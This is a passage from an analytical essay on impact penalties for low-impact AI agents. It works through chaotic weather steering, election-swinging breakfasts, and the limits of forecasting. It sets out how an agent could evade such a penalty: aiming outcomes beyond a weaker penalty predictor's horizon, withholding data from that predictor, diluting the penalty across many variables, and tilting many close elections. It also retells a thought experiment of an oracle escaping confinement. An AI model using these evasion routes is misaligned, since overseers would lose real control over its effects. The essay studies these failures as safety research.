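The proof starts from the definition of total variation distance, in which each event can consist of many smaller events, as *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) explains. Every set of cells is also the set of all worlds in those cells. The maximum on the left is therefore taken over some of the sets used for the maximum on the right, so it cannot be larger. Examples of such an f are a rule that deletes all readings after a certain date and a rule that replaces ten tracks with a count.

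A large distance between summaries proves that the agent has changed the world. When the distance is small, the agent may have left the world alone, or it may have changed something the summaries leave out. A better formula applied to the same summaries can't distinguish these two cases, because the summaries lack the information needed to do so.

Designers deliberately discard information when they coarsen a summary, to reduce the distance measured for harmless actions. They want to discard accidental differences and keep steered ones. But a storm on track 3 is the same storm whether or not the agent chose it, so it belongs in the same cell in both cases. The cases differ only in how probable that cell was, and this difference can appear only if the summary records the track.

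### A penalty predictor weaker than the planner

Armstrong and Levinstein's defence requires the agent itself to estimate the penalty R, because it would then use any forecast its plan relies on to estimate the penalty too. The defence fails if the model that computes the penalty has less information than the model that chooses the actions.

Suppose the planner's estimate of the doubling map's starting value is accurate to about 10^-11, and the penalty predictor's estimate is accurate only to 10^-9. The planner picks a nudge that puts x into the target bin at step 30 with near certainty. In the penalty predictor's forecast, the possible end points cover the whole interval with or without the nudge, and each bin has a probability between 1% and 2%. R is therefore at most about 0.01, although the agent has fixed the outcome.

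The planner needs only a modest advantage for this. Its estimate of the starting state is a hundred times more precise than the penalty predictor's, but because errors double at every step, it can forecast fewer than seven steps further ahead. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, the same advantage would extend the forecast by about thirteen days. If the planner aimed at step 23 instead, the penalty predictor could still predict x to within a bin, and the penalty would work. An agent trying to steer outcomes without being penalized would therefore target times that its planner can forecast but its penalty predictor can't.

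A designer might well build an agent with two models, because estimating millions or billions of variables in two different worlds would take a lot of computing and a simpler model would take less. Safety is another reason. Naiff and Goel worry that an agent's concept of impact will drift away from the human one as the agent learns more about the world. They suggest training the concept on human ratings after the agent has learned its world model, possibly as a separate classifier, so that further learning does not disturb it. But if the classifier stays fixed while the planner keeps learning about the atmosphere, the gap between them will widen.

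The agent could benefit without falsifying anything, for example by subscribing to a better weather service for its planner and leaving the penalty predictor with the old one. Naiff and Goel rule out tampering in their discussion of the coarse penalty, but it isn't clear that failing to share data counts as tampering. Elsewhere they argue that an agent has a stronger incentive to corrupt its world model than an ordinary reward signal, because believing that its impact is low also helps it pursue its goals in the real world. The same reasoning would apply to withholding data from the penalty predictor.

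Making the penalty predictor much stronger than the planner causes the opposite trouble. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this in a measure based on whether anyone could later detect that the agent had run. Here P′ is the agent's own limited estimator, with expectation E′, and P is an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The agent estimates what P would conclude about a future event g, given background information b:

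R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

The difference is inside the expectation, so the agent compares the two worlds before averaging. If the ideal reasoner could trace a butterfly effect through the weather, R would be large even for accidents that the agent could never have predicted. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that a reasoner with complete access to the future slice might always detect the agent, however little it did. As a fallback, they propose measuring how large a random sample of the slice the reasoner needs before the expected odds exceed ten to one. The original defence avoids this problem by using one forecast for both purposes, and it weakens as soon as the two forecasts differ in either direction.

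### Butterfly effects exempted by rule

Instead of relying on the agent's ignorance, a designer might exempt butterfly effects. Krakovna warned about a rule like this, under which the penalty counts only effects that are easy to predict. If the rule counts any effect the agent can predict, it is the same as the original defence. If the designer decides in advance which effects are unpredictable, those effects stay exempt even after the agent learns to predict them.

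In Arbital's example of the distinction, a known lightning strike counts as foreseeable and the effects on future hurricanes do not. This is accurate for a weak forecaster. But if the designer writes a fixed list into the penalty that counts lightning and exempts hurricanes, the list will be wrong for an agent that can predict where a hurricane will go.

The failure is easy to see in the mathematics. One way to exempt the weather is to compare the two worlds under the same weather, W:

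R = max over cells of |P(cell | X, W) − P(cell | ¬X, W)|

Armstrong and Levinstein use an equation of the same form, with the agent's message O in place of W, to deliberately exempt the content of the message. Suppose a town has an 80% chance of flooding if the storm takes track 3, and never floods otherwise. With the agent off, the probability of a flood is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. With the agent steering, it is 80%. But given a W in which the storm took track 3, the probability is 80% in both worlds. The penalty therefore omits the difference of 72 percentage points, because it covers what the agent does about a storm but not which storm the agent brings about.

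Armstrong and Levinstein's reason for excusing a breakfast that decides an election can be read in two ways. One is that many minor effects could have swung such a close election, but this would also excuse a cook who knew exactly how the voter would react to apricots. The other is that the agent could not have predicted the result, in which case that cook is responsible. Only the second reading supports their defence against steering, and a designer who took the first as a general rule would create the loophole.

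### Dilution across very many cells

The published formula for R has a separate fault. R is the largest difference in any single cell's probability between the two worlds, and that difference can't exceed the larger of the cell's two probabilities. So if no cell has a probability above b in either world, R can't exceed b, whatever the agent does.

With a long list of variables, every cell is very improbable. Take 30 yes-or-no variables that behave like independent fair coins when the agent is off. There are 2^30 cells, each with a probability of 2^-30, or about 10^-9. The agent now steers ten of the variables to values it has chosen and leaves the other twenty alone. The cells with the right ten values each rise to 2^-20, and all the others fall to zero. The largest gap is

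R = 2^-20 − 2^-30 ≈ 0.00000095

or roughly one in a million. But the chance of getting those ten values together has gone from 2^-10, about one in a thousand, to certainty. The total variation distance is 1 − 2^-10, or 0.999.

| Variables the agent fixes, out of 30 | R by the largest single gap | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000009 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00000095 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.00098 | 0.999999 |
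| 29 | 0.5 | almost exactly 1 |
| 30 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |

An agent that fixes 20 of the 30 variables the designer chose to record gets less than a thousandth of the maximum penalty. With 300 variables, fixing ten of them gives an R of about 5 × 10^-88.

The formula still fails even though real variables are neither independent nor evenly balanced. If a thousand independent variables each had a 99% chance of taking their usual value, the most likely cell would have a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Armstrong and Levinstein want far more variables than that.

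Adding variables can therefore weaken the penalty. If the list contained only the ten variables that the agent fixes, R would be 0.999. Adding the other twenty, which the agent doesn't touch, divides R by about a million. Armstrong and Levinstein expected the opposite, writing that each further variable should make a loophole harder for the agent to find. That is correct for the total variation distance, which can't fall when the summary gets finer. But the largest single gap doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because splitting a cell can divide one large gap into many tiny ones.

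This follows by arithmetic from their formula, which they offered as one option, remarking that "softer" versions might work too. But one softer version, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared gaps), also shrinks as the cells multiply. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) notes that this distance is at most √(2b) if no outcome has a probability above b under either distribution. In the example with 30 variables, the limit is about 0.0014 and the actual distance is about 0.001. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps, doesn't shrink.

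So the fault lies in how the formula combines the cells, not in coarse graining. Another measure in the same paper doesn't have this fault. It takes the largest change in expected value across a large set of utility functions. If one of those functions equals 1 when the ten steered variables have the agent's chosen values and 0 otherwise, its expected value rises by 0.999, however many other variables exist. The designer would still need a set broad enough to include such a function.

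### Why a heavier penalty does not help

The natural response to a penalty that doesn't restrain the agent is to make it heavier. Compare a plan that includes steering with the same plan without it. The agent prefers to steer when

u(steering) − u(ordinary) > μ × (R(steering) − R(ordinary))

If the penalty doesn't register the steered outcome, the right-hand side is zero for every μ, as it was when the agent steered the storm away from the power line.

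When dilution is the cause, R is tiny but not zero, so a large enough μ would eventually deter the agent, but it would deter harmless plans first. Suppose the summary has one cell for a quiet day, with a probability of 0.5. On the other days there is a storm, described as before by 30 fair yes-or-no variables. A modest plan raises the chance of a quiet day from 0.500 to 0.501, giving R = 0.001. A steering plan leaves that chance alone but fixes ten features of any storm that occurs, giving R ≈ 0.0000005. R is about two thousand times larger for the modest plan, although the total variation distance is only 0.001 for that plan and 0.4995 for the steering plan. To penalize the steering plan by even ten points, the designer would need a μ of about 21 million. The penalty for the modest plan would then be 21,000 points, while the agent can earn at most 1,000.

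Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure of starting with a huge μ and lowering it until the agent acts could even select for steering. A plan beats doing nothing once μ is below the plan's u divided by its R. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest production earns 990 points with an R of 0.01. It becomes worthwhile when μ falls below 99,000. Steering a storm to stop a lorry from collecting a hundred paperclips from the agent's warehouse earns 100 points with an R of 0.000001. That becomes worthwhile when μ falls below 100 million, so the agent's first action as the designer lowers μ is to steer the storm.

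The designer might then see a hundred paperclips in the warehouse and nothing unusual elsewhere, and conclude that this μ was both safe and useful. Naiff and Goel are doubtful about tuning μ for a related reason. The agent may know of some long-term effects that are unforeseen by the people judging whether its behaviour is still in the safe range.

The agent's preparations again count against it. If the measurements and computing for the storm plan raised its R to 0.001, the plan would become worthwhile only at about 100,000, almost the same point as honest production.

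## Four test cases and what they show

Each case in Filan's 2019 list of test cases for low-impact agents describes a task, the agent's options, and usually the option a good impact penalty should lead it to choose. In two cases the agent has to cool a data centre on a planet with chaotic weather, where it can have a reason to steer storms. In two others it cooks breakfast for a voter who will decide an election. Filan based the weather cases on Arbital's entry about low impact. One breakfast case comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's paper and the other from a conversation with Armstrong.

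### Cooling a data centre with an ice age

In Chaotic Weather, the agent can do nothing, cool the data centre normally, or start a new ice age. The ice age cools the data centre more efficiently, and it disturbs the molecules of the atmosphere no more than normal cooling does, since almost any action will eventually move nearly all of them. Filan wants the agent to cool the data centre normally, because an agent that does nothing here would do nothing anywhere, and the ice age would be bad for the people now alive.

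Under a fine-grained penalty on displaced molecules, the agent stays idle if μ is large. If μ is small enough for the agent to act, it starts the ice age, which cools better at the same maximum penalty.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions from atypical ones, which helps explain why this is so damaging. Typical actions, such as moving around, are needed for a wide variety of tasks. A penalty that blocks only atypical actions, such as firing a weapon, therefore does little harm to an agent's normal work. But the atmosphere is sensitive to a cooling fan as well as to a bomb, so a penalty on changes to molecules also blocks the fan.

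Filan suggests ignoring the momentum of individual molecules and recording the average momentum in each region. Average momentum is roughly what people call wind. To detect an ice age, the designer would also want to record temperature, which depends on the molecules' average kinetic energy. Random changes in molecular motion barely affect these averages because there are so many molecules. A cubic centimetre of air holds about 2.5 × 10^19 of them, and reshuffling their motions at random changes their average kinetic energy by less than one part in a billion, whereas cooling the air by six degrees Celsius lowers it by about 2%.

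A regional average still varies with the weather. Suppose the temperature in a town on a given July day follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and normal cooling changes which temperature occurs without changing the odds. If the penalty compares complete futures before averaging, the two temperatures differ by 4.5 degrees on average. For an ice age that is six degrees colder, the average difference is 6.8 degrees, which is not much larger. If the agent estimates the two distributions first and then compares them, the total variation distance is 0 for normal cooling and about 0.55 for the ice age. A coarse penalty of the kind Armstrong and Levinstein proposed should therefore pass this case easily, especially as an ice age would change thousands of other variables too.

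### Hurricanes aimed at industrial nations

In Chaotic Hurricanes, the same agent has a more selective plan available. Whatever the agent does will create some hurricanes and eliminate others, so their total number stays roughly constant. If it cools the data centre normally, the resulting hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. It could instead hit industrial nations with hurricanes and destroy their ability to emit greenhouse gases, which warm the Earth and make the data centre harder to cool. The storms would leave the data centre mostly unaffected. Filan again wants the agent to cool the data centre normally.

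This is a very indirect way to cool a building. Much of the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries, so ending emissions would mainly prevent further warming. But as with the paperclip maker's storm, even a slight saving is reason enough to act if the hurricanes add nothing to the penalty.

Suppose ten hurricanes make landfall each year, and each has a 20% chance of striking an industrial coast when the agent is off (these numbers are invented). Suppose also that the agent can't predict how normal cooling will change their paths.

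| What the penalty compares | Agent off | Cool normally | Direct the hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of air molecules | baseline | maximum penalty | maximum penalty |
| Number of hurricanes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected hurricanes on industrial coasts | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Only the measure in the last row distinguishes the attack from normal cooling. A count of molecules fails because both plans already score the maximum (Arbital's permissiveness problem). A count of hurricanes fails because, like any conserved total, it is the same under both plans.

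However, the last row depends on an assumption that is hard to maintain. An agent that can direct ten hurricanes must forecast them well, so it will probably also know where they would go under normal cooling and where they would have gone if it had never run. Suppose one would have hit an empty beach without the agent, and normal cooling moves it to another empty beach 500 kilometres away. If the summary records the exact place of each landfall, the total variation distance is 1 for both this harmless change and the attack. The penalty therefore distinguishes the plans only while the agent forecasts too poorly to carry out the attack.

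The designer can avoid this by recording what hurricanes do to people, such as deaths, ruined houses and lost factory output. Moving a storm between empty beaches changes none of these, even if the agent foresees every detail. This choice of variables already reflects what people care about. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that current ways of measuring deviation from a baseline still need some notion of value. They observe that the same chaotic dynamics can produce both ordinary weather changes and a hurricane, although people care far more about the hurricane.

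A summary that covers the right quantities can still hide harm if it gives only totals. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that cures cancer and then takes offsetting actions to keep the Earth's annual death statistics constant. If the summary contained only the world's total deaths, the data-centre agent could do the reverse, preventing enough deaths elsewhere to balance those in the hurricanes. Separate figures for each nation would make that much harder.

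An agent with this much control could also cool the data centre normally and then nudge the air so that every hurricane lands where it would have landed without the agent. Filan doesn't list this option. If the baseline is the world without the agent, the penalty on landfalls would be zero. Similarly, in the doubling map, an agent that has added 2^-31 to the state can subtract it again at the same step. Nobody would be hurt, but the agent would be controlling hurricanes around the world to cool a data centre, and it would need the same forecasts and equipment as for the attack.

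### A breakfast that decides an election

Apricots or Biscuits is Filan's version of the polling-day breakfast. The agent cooks for Charlie, a fickle swing voter who turns out to be the median voter, so Charlie's vote will be decisive. Without the agent, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, which are a perfectly common breakfast, and would vote for Bob after eating them. (In Armstrong and Levinstein's original, apricots were the dish that changed the result.)

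A penalty on every physical detail reaches its maximum for either dish. With a coarse penalty, the result depends on whether the list includes the election winner and on how much the agent knows. If the agent knows that serving biscuits will get Bob elected, the total variation distance is 0 for apricots and 1 for biscuits. If it has no idea how Charlie will react, the distance is close to 0 for both. Filan reports that impact penalties typically lead the agent to serve apricots.

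Armstrong and Levinstein would excuse the agent for changing the result, since so many other small events could have done the same. It also seems absurd for a cook to refuse someone biscuits for constitutional reasons.

Part of the disagreement disappears once one asks what the cook knows. Suppose a million other people vote, each as likely to choose Alice as Bob. The chance that they split exactly evenly and leave the decision to Charlie is

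√(2 / (π × 1,000,000)) ≈ 0.0008

A cook who is certain how Charlie will react to biscuits, but knows nothing about the other votes, changes Bob's chance of winning by 0.0008. With μ at 1,000, the penalty is 0.8 points, and a pleased customer might well be worth that much. If the cook also knows that the other million votes are tied, the penalty for the same biscuits is 1,000 points. Armstrong and Levinstein describe their voter as capricious and unpredictable, so their verdict fits the cook who knows less. Filan stipulates which breakfast leads to which vote, and if the agent knows this too, the case for calling biscuits low impact is much weaker.

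### Many close calls

Filan's worry about selection pressure remains even if that verdict is right for a single election. Rain and late buses decide close elections too, but they don't favour the same side each time.

Suppose 20 independent close calls each have a 50% chance of some outcome, such as a win for the party that promises cheap electricity. An agent that prefers this outcome raises each chance to 60%.

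| | Each at 50% | Each at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wins | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of at least 11 wins | 41% | 76% |
| Chance of at least 15 wins | 2% | 13% |

Two extra wins are hard to notice, because the party would win twelve or more of the twenty contests by luck about a quarter of the time. But its chance of winning most of them has almost doubled. With a hundred close contests instead of twenty, the same shift in odds raises that chance from 46% to 97%.

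The total variation distance is 0.1 for a single contest, about 0.34 for twenty together and about 0.69 for a hundred. A designer who records all the contests together will therefore see the pressure build up, but one who exempts close calls because anything could have decided them will record zero for each contest, however many there are.

The influence could also be spread over many agents. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, though they call this a patch for a particular issue. It may not be enough for decisions that are nearly tied. If twenty agents have the same goal and each settles one close election, they will all favour the same party even if they ignore each other.

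Armstrong and Levinstein want this kind of influence in one of their own designs. They imagine an AI that picks one stock out of a thousand, where a random pick would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best performer. The penalty compares only worlds in which the chosen stock performs best, so the AI can make that outcome much more likely without being penalised. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it pushes people towards something they might have achieved anyway. In that design, people choose which outcome the AI may make more likely. Under a general exemption for outcomes that could easily have gone either way, the agent would make that choice, perhaps without anyone knowing which outcome it had chosen.

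### A breakfast that nobody else could make

The Normality or Mega-Breakfast case rules out the excuse that any cook might have done the same. The AI can make a normal breakfast, after which Charlie votes for Norman, or a mega-breakfast, after which Charlie votes for Meg. The mega-breakfast is more delicious, filling and nutritious than any other breakfast, and so intricate that only this AI can make it.

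Filan isn't sure what the agent should do, but his instinct is that it should make the normal breakfast, which impact penalties also typically produce. He thinks that if the normal breakfast is right here, apricots seem right in the earlier case, because in both cases the agent changes the winner of an election by giving Charlie something nicer to eat.

Armstrong and Levinstein's reason would also excuse the mega-breakfast, since extraordinary food can swing a close election by accident just as easily. Someone who accepts the biscuits but rejects the mega-breakfast therefore needs another reason. The obvious one is that the mega-breakfast gives the agent an influence no human cook would have had.

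We can make this precise by changing the baseline to an ordinary cook in the agent's place, who would have served Charlie biscuits 40% of the time. The agent's biscuits then raise Bob's chance from 0.4 to 1, a difference of 0.6, while the mega-breakfast raises Meg's from 0 to 1. So a rarer dish gets a larger penalty on this baseline, but with μ at 1,000 the biscuits would still incur one of 600 points. Filan's inference from one breakfast to the other seems mostly right, provided the agent knows how Charlie will vote.

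### Size, foresight or purpose

The four cases separate three possible reasons for counting an outcome as the agent's impact: it is large, the agent foresaw it, or the agent chose its action to bring it about. A simple test for purpose is whether the agent would still have preferred the same action if the outcome hadn't followed from it. The designer would have to exempt the assigned task, since the agent also cools the data centre on purpose.

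| | Chaotic Weather | Chaotic Hurricanes | Apricots or Biscuits | Normality or Mega-Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filan's answer | cool normally | cool normally | leans towards apricots | leans towards normal |
| Count by size | do nothing | do nothing | apricots | normal |
| Count by foresight | cool normally | depends on the variables | apricots, if the agent knows the vote | normal, if the agent knows the vote |
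| Count by purpose | cool normally | cool normally | biscuits | mega-breakfast |

Judging by the size of effects gives the wrong answer in both weather cases, because the accidental butterfly effects of normal cooling are as large as many effects an agent could cause deliberately. It gives Filan's answers about breakfast only if one considers the election and ignores the weather, because apricots have butterfly effects too.

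The purpose test works well in the weather cases. The agent would have no interest in directing hurricanes at industrial nations if their emissions didn't warm the data centre, so the devastation counts. The agent would cool the building normally whichever empty beach the storms then hit, so the changed landfall doesn't count. In the breakfast cases, the agent would serve the nicer food even if Charlie weren't voting. The test therefore supports Armstrong and Levinstein's verdict on biscuits, but it also permits the mega-breakfast.

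However, judging effects by purpose would also excuse the kind of accident that led people to propose impact penalties. A robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room would take the same path if the vase were unbreakable, so breaking it is not part of the robot's purpose. Similarly, an agent might release a new refrigerant to cool a data centre, knowing that it will cause an ice age, and the ice age would still count as an unintended by-product.

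Judging by purpose may also miss some selection pressure. Suppose well-fed voters are slightly kinder to whoever is already in office. An agent that cooks twenty decisive voters their favorite breakfasts will then help twenty incumbents, even though it chose every dish for its taste. If this raises each incumbent's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the effect is the same as if the agent had intended it. A designer who relied on purpose would also need to find out why the agent chose an action (see "Proposed repairs and what each one costs").

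Foresight covers the vase, the refrigerant and the incumbents, because the agent can predict all of them. It also covers the directed hurricanes if the summary records the harm they do, and it is probably the best single criterion of the three. But it becomes more restrictive as the agent learns more. A cook who could foresee how every breakfast would affect every close election would have no neutral dish to serve. Apricots are safe in Filan's case only because Charlie would have eaten them anyway. A well-informed agent with many customers could keep the penalty low only by giving all of them whatever they would have had without the agent.

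## Whether an agent could know enough to steer

Filan stipulates that the agent in his hurricane case can direct storms. That is fair in a test case, but the argument for chaotic leverage needs an agent that can actually tell which small disturbance leads to which outcome. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) assumed for one of his measures that AIs can't unravel chaos and will instead track averages such as temperature and pressure. Several commenters on his post tested that assumption.

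### A sneeze that prevents a hurricane

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which is penalized for how much the world differs from one without its answer. Someone asks it whether a certain computer program ever halts. It answers yes, seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle works this out and, to reduce its penalty, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

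An agent using chaotic leverage must know what a sneeze will do to cause the butterfly effect it wants, just as Yudkowsky's oracle must know this to cancel one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a sneeze can be causally connected to a hurricane without changing its probability. He suggested treating the hurricane as the XOR of a million events, each a 0 or a 1, so that it happens if the number of 1s is odd. Changing any single event then creates or prevents the hurricane. But someone who doesn't know the other events has no reason to think that a sneeze will prevent a hurricane rather than cause one, so for them the probability is 50% either way, much as in Park's account of the butterfly and the tornado.

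The commenter wedrifid objected that this "background probability" exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know what will happen. In Yudkowsky's story, the laws of physics lead to a hurricane only if there is no sneeze. That is true of the story, but Armstrong's penalty uses the AI's own beliefs, so the AI's ignorance is what counts. Christiano also thought that many of the inputs would be quantum events, which nobody could know in advance. For a fully deterministic world, he appealed to Yao's XOR lemma, a result in complexity theory. Roughly, if a computer of limited power can't reliably predict each of many independent events, it can barely beat chance at predicting their XOR.

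### What partial knowledge is worth

Christiano first said that learning about one event is informative only if you have nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. wedrifid corrected him, saying that you need some information, however slight, about every other event.

The mathematics shows what each of them got right. Suppose the agent controls one event and guesses the value of each other event i correctly with probability p_i, making its mistakes independently. Its usable bias is

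β = (2p_1 − 1) × (2p_2 − 1) × … × (2p_n − 1)

With two other events and 90% accuracy on each, β is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The agent gets the XOR of the two right if both guesses are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so it is right 82% of the time, which equals (1 + β) / 2. It can therefore set the probability of a hurricane to 82% or 18% by choosing whether to cause the sneeze. The gap is β, which is also the total variation distance between the hurricane's distributions under the two choices. So again, a penalty that records the hurricane rises with the agent's power to steer it.

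If one of the inputs is a fair coin, its p is 0.5, so its factor and β are both zero. The agent then can't steer, even if it knows the other 999,998 events perfectly. wedrifid pointed out that β is above zero if the agent knows a little about every event. Christiano replied that β falls exponentially with the number of events the agent doesn't know almost perfectly, and that a number like 2^(−billion) is effectively zero for most purposes.

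Here is what happens when the agent knows each of the other inputs with 99.9% accuracy:

| Other inputs | Usable bias β | Chance of getting the wanted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.135 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^-9 | 50.0000001% |

When the accuracy is high, β is close to e^(−2m), where m is the number of mistakes the agent expects to make across all the inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the agent expects one mistake and has lost most of its power. To keep the same bias with Christiano's million events, it could be wrong about each event only once in a million times. If hurricanes work like XOR, the agent has no realistic hope of using chaotic leverage to steer them.

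### Where a hurricane may differ from XOR

XOR makes the outcome equally sensitive to every input, which is an extreme assumption. In many unstable systems, most disturbances die away and only a few kinds grow. If only ten of the 1,000 inputs matter and the agent can tell which, its bias is 0.98 instead of 0.135. (In the doubling map, about seven binary digits of the starting value determine the bin at step 30.) Christiano thought he could relax the XOR model as long as hurricanes were sufficiently sensitive to many different inputs. They may well be, but that is a claim about the weather that doesn't follow from the mathematics of XOR.

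Outcomes close to a threshold are also easier to influence. Suppose the agent has one vote in an election with 1,000 other voters, knows each of their votes with 99.9% accuracy, and counts an exact tie among them. The count probably contains a mistake or two, but mistakes in opposite directions cancel, so the chance of a real tie, which the agent's vote would break, is about 47%. With 10,000 other voters it is still about 13%, whereas if the outcome were the XOR of the votes, the agent would have a bias of only two parts in a billion. Near ties are rare, so the agent would have to wait for one, but looking for finely balanced outcomes still seems much more realistic than tracing the effects of a sneeze.

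The amplifier may also be predictable, as in an example from wedrifid. Researchers ask an oracle whether a program halts, and the program is designed so that halting proves a theorem. The oracle sees that the theorem, unknown to the researchers, is a prerequisite for a discovery in applied physics that would lead to a new way to produce energy. It can roughly predict the consequences from what it knows of psychology and economics. Refusing to answer would also have an effect, because it would reveal how important the question was.

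Yudkowsky welcomed this example because a single predictable butterfly effect refutes the hope that the effects of every small act cancel out. The example is weaker evidence for chaotic leverage, because a coarse model can predict the effects of a useful theorem, as it can those of a persuasive advertisement. Christiano replied by proposing to seal the AI in a box and compare the worlds outside it only over the next hour (see "Proposed repairs and what each one costs").

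The XOR model also leaves out time. Tomorrow's wind depends mostly on a few large features that forecasters already know well, while next month's may depend on almost everything. So the agent's chances of steering depend on how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

### A horizon that better instruments barely move

In a simple chaotic system, the predictability horizon is

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

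where δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Each tenfold improvement in δ adds the same amount of time, so there is no final limit.

In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) explain why this formula is of little use for the atmosphere. In a turbulent flow, it holds only while both errors are smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies. They take a wind of 10 metres per second and a length of one kilometre as typical values. By their formulas, the smallest eddies are then about 0.2 millimetres across, and an error at that scale grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every three milliseconds. To predict one more second ahead at this scale, an agent would have to make its initial error about 10^137 times smaller.

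Errors in larger eddies grow more slowly. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that some deterministic fluids can therefore be predicted only up to a finite horizon, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, calls this the real butterfly effect, because Lorenz's better-known 1963 model has no such limit. An error among tiny eddies soon spoils the forecast for slightly larger ones, then for clouds, and eventually for cyclones, with each step up in size taking longer than the one before. So each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest eddies they can measure accurately, they gain less forecast time than they did from the previous halving.

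The gains form a geometric series. Let k be the wavenumber of an eddy, which doubles when its size halves, and let E(k) be the kinetic energy at that wavenumber. Turbulence theory gives the eddy's turnover time, roughly how long it takes to move its own length, as

τ(k) ∝ k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

In three-dimensional turbulence E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), so τ(k) is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If an error takes time T to spread across the largest step, the total is

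T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 T

Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, reconstruct the calculation from Lorenz's tables, where the first term is 6.7 days. With a constant ratio of 0.63, the series gives these horizons:

| Shortest wavelength known without error | Horizon for the largest weather patterns |
|---|---|
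| 40,000 km | 6.7 days |
| 20,000 km | 10.9 days |
| 10,000 km | 13.6 days |
| 2,500 km | 16.3 days |
| 78 km | 17.9 days |
| 38 m | 18.1 days |
| no lower limit | 18.1 days |

An agent that improved its measurements from 78 kilometres to 38 metres would gain about four hours. Perfectly measuring everything smaller would add less than two minutes.

These figures make steering hard for an agent that wants to act once and wait. The cascade that lets its tiny nudge affect a storm within weeks also lets every other tiny disturbance do so. As in the doubling map, the nudge must be larger than the agent's measurement error but too small for the coarse summary to record.

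Even perfect measurements go out of date, because thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules, continues after the agent has made them. Valadão and colleagues note that this noise becomes significant below the size of the smallest eddies. It affects how predictable the larger eddies are, but not their statistics. Heninger and Johnson (2023) add in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, which chaos can amplify until large-scale motion becomes unpredictable. They conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns in predicting chaotic systems, though a superintelligence might still be better than people at predicting their statistics.

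### The dispute over the two-week limit

Shen and colleagues don't think Lorenz's calculation established a firm limit. They computed the ratio between successive steps from his tables and found that it wasn't constant. If the ratio is written as 2^(−m), m should be 0.667 throughout, but it ranges from about 0.50 to 2.17. They also object that the turnover times in the theory aren't the same quantity as the times in Lorenz's tables, which measure how long an error takes to reach its maximum at each size. They say the familiar two-week figure came from a different model in the 1960s, in which errors doubled every five days.

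They also point out that the sum is finite only because Lorenz considered a sequence of sizes in which each is half the last. If one includes every whole-number wavenumber instead, the sum becomes

1 + 2^(−2/3) + 3^(−2/3) + 4^(−2/3) + …

which grows without limit. This is correct as mathematics, but it seems weak as evidence for a long horizon. It would mean that an error needs a full turnover time to spread from wavenumber 1,000 to wavenumber 999, although eddies of those sizes are almost identical. It does show that the figure of 2.7 depends on an assumption about how errors move between scales.

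The result also depends on the energy spectrum. If E(k) were proportional to k^(−3), as it roughly is for the largest weather systems, the formula above would give every eddy the same turnover time, and each halving would add as much time as the last. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that Lorenz's theory is widely accepted but his model less so, mainly because he combined a two-dimensional equation with a k^(−5/3) spectrum. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) found that, in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many scales can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

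The two sides also disagree about literal butterflies. In *Butterfly effects* (2024), Pielke, Shen and Zeng answered Palmer's article with a letter arguing that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction dominates at so small a scale. Palmer replied there that their model was plausible but heuristic, and that nobody had rigorously proved or disproved the real butterfly effect. He cited work suggesting that large-scale flows may be sensitive even to the motion of single molecules. The next year, Campbell quoted Pielke's answer as "a categorical NO".

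The simulations by Valadão and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. The simulations used a shell model, which sorts a flow's eddies by size and ignores where they are. A disturbance confined to the smallest scales can shrink at first, as Pielke would expect, and then start to grow. Thermal noise limits how far it shrinks.

Neither view makes steering easy. If Palmer is right, a very small nudge can change the weather within weeks, but so can countless other events that the agent doesn't know about. If Pielke is right, those other events mostly die out, which makes forecasting easier, but the agent's smallest nudges die out too. The agent would then have to make larger nudges, which the coarse summary is more likely to record.

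### Large-scale errors matter more than tiny eddies

Forecasts usually fail well before the theoretical limit. Dale Durran, an atmospheric scientist, argues that slight errors in the large-scale state of the atmosphere matter more in practice than complete ignorance of the smallest motions. In detailed simulations of two winter storms, the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths.

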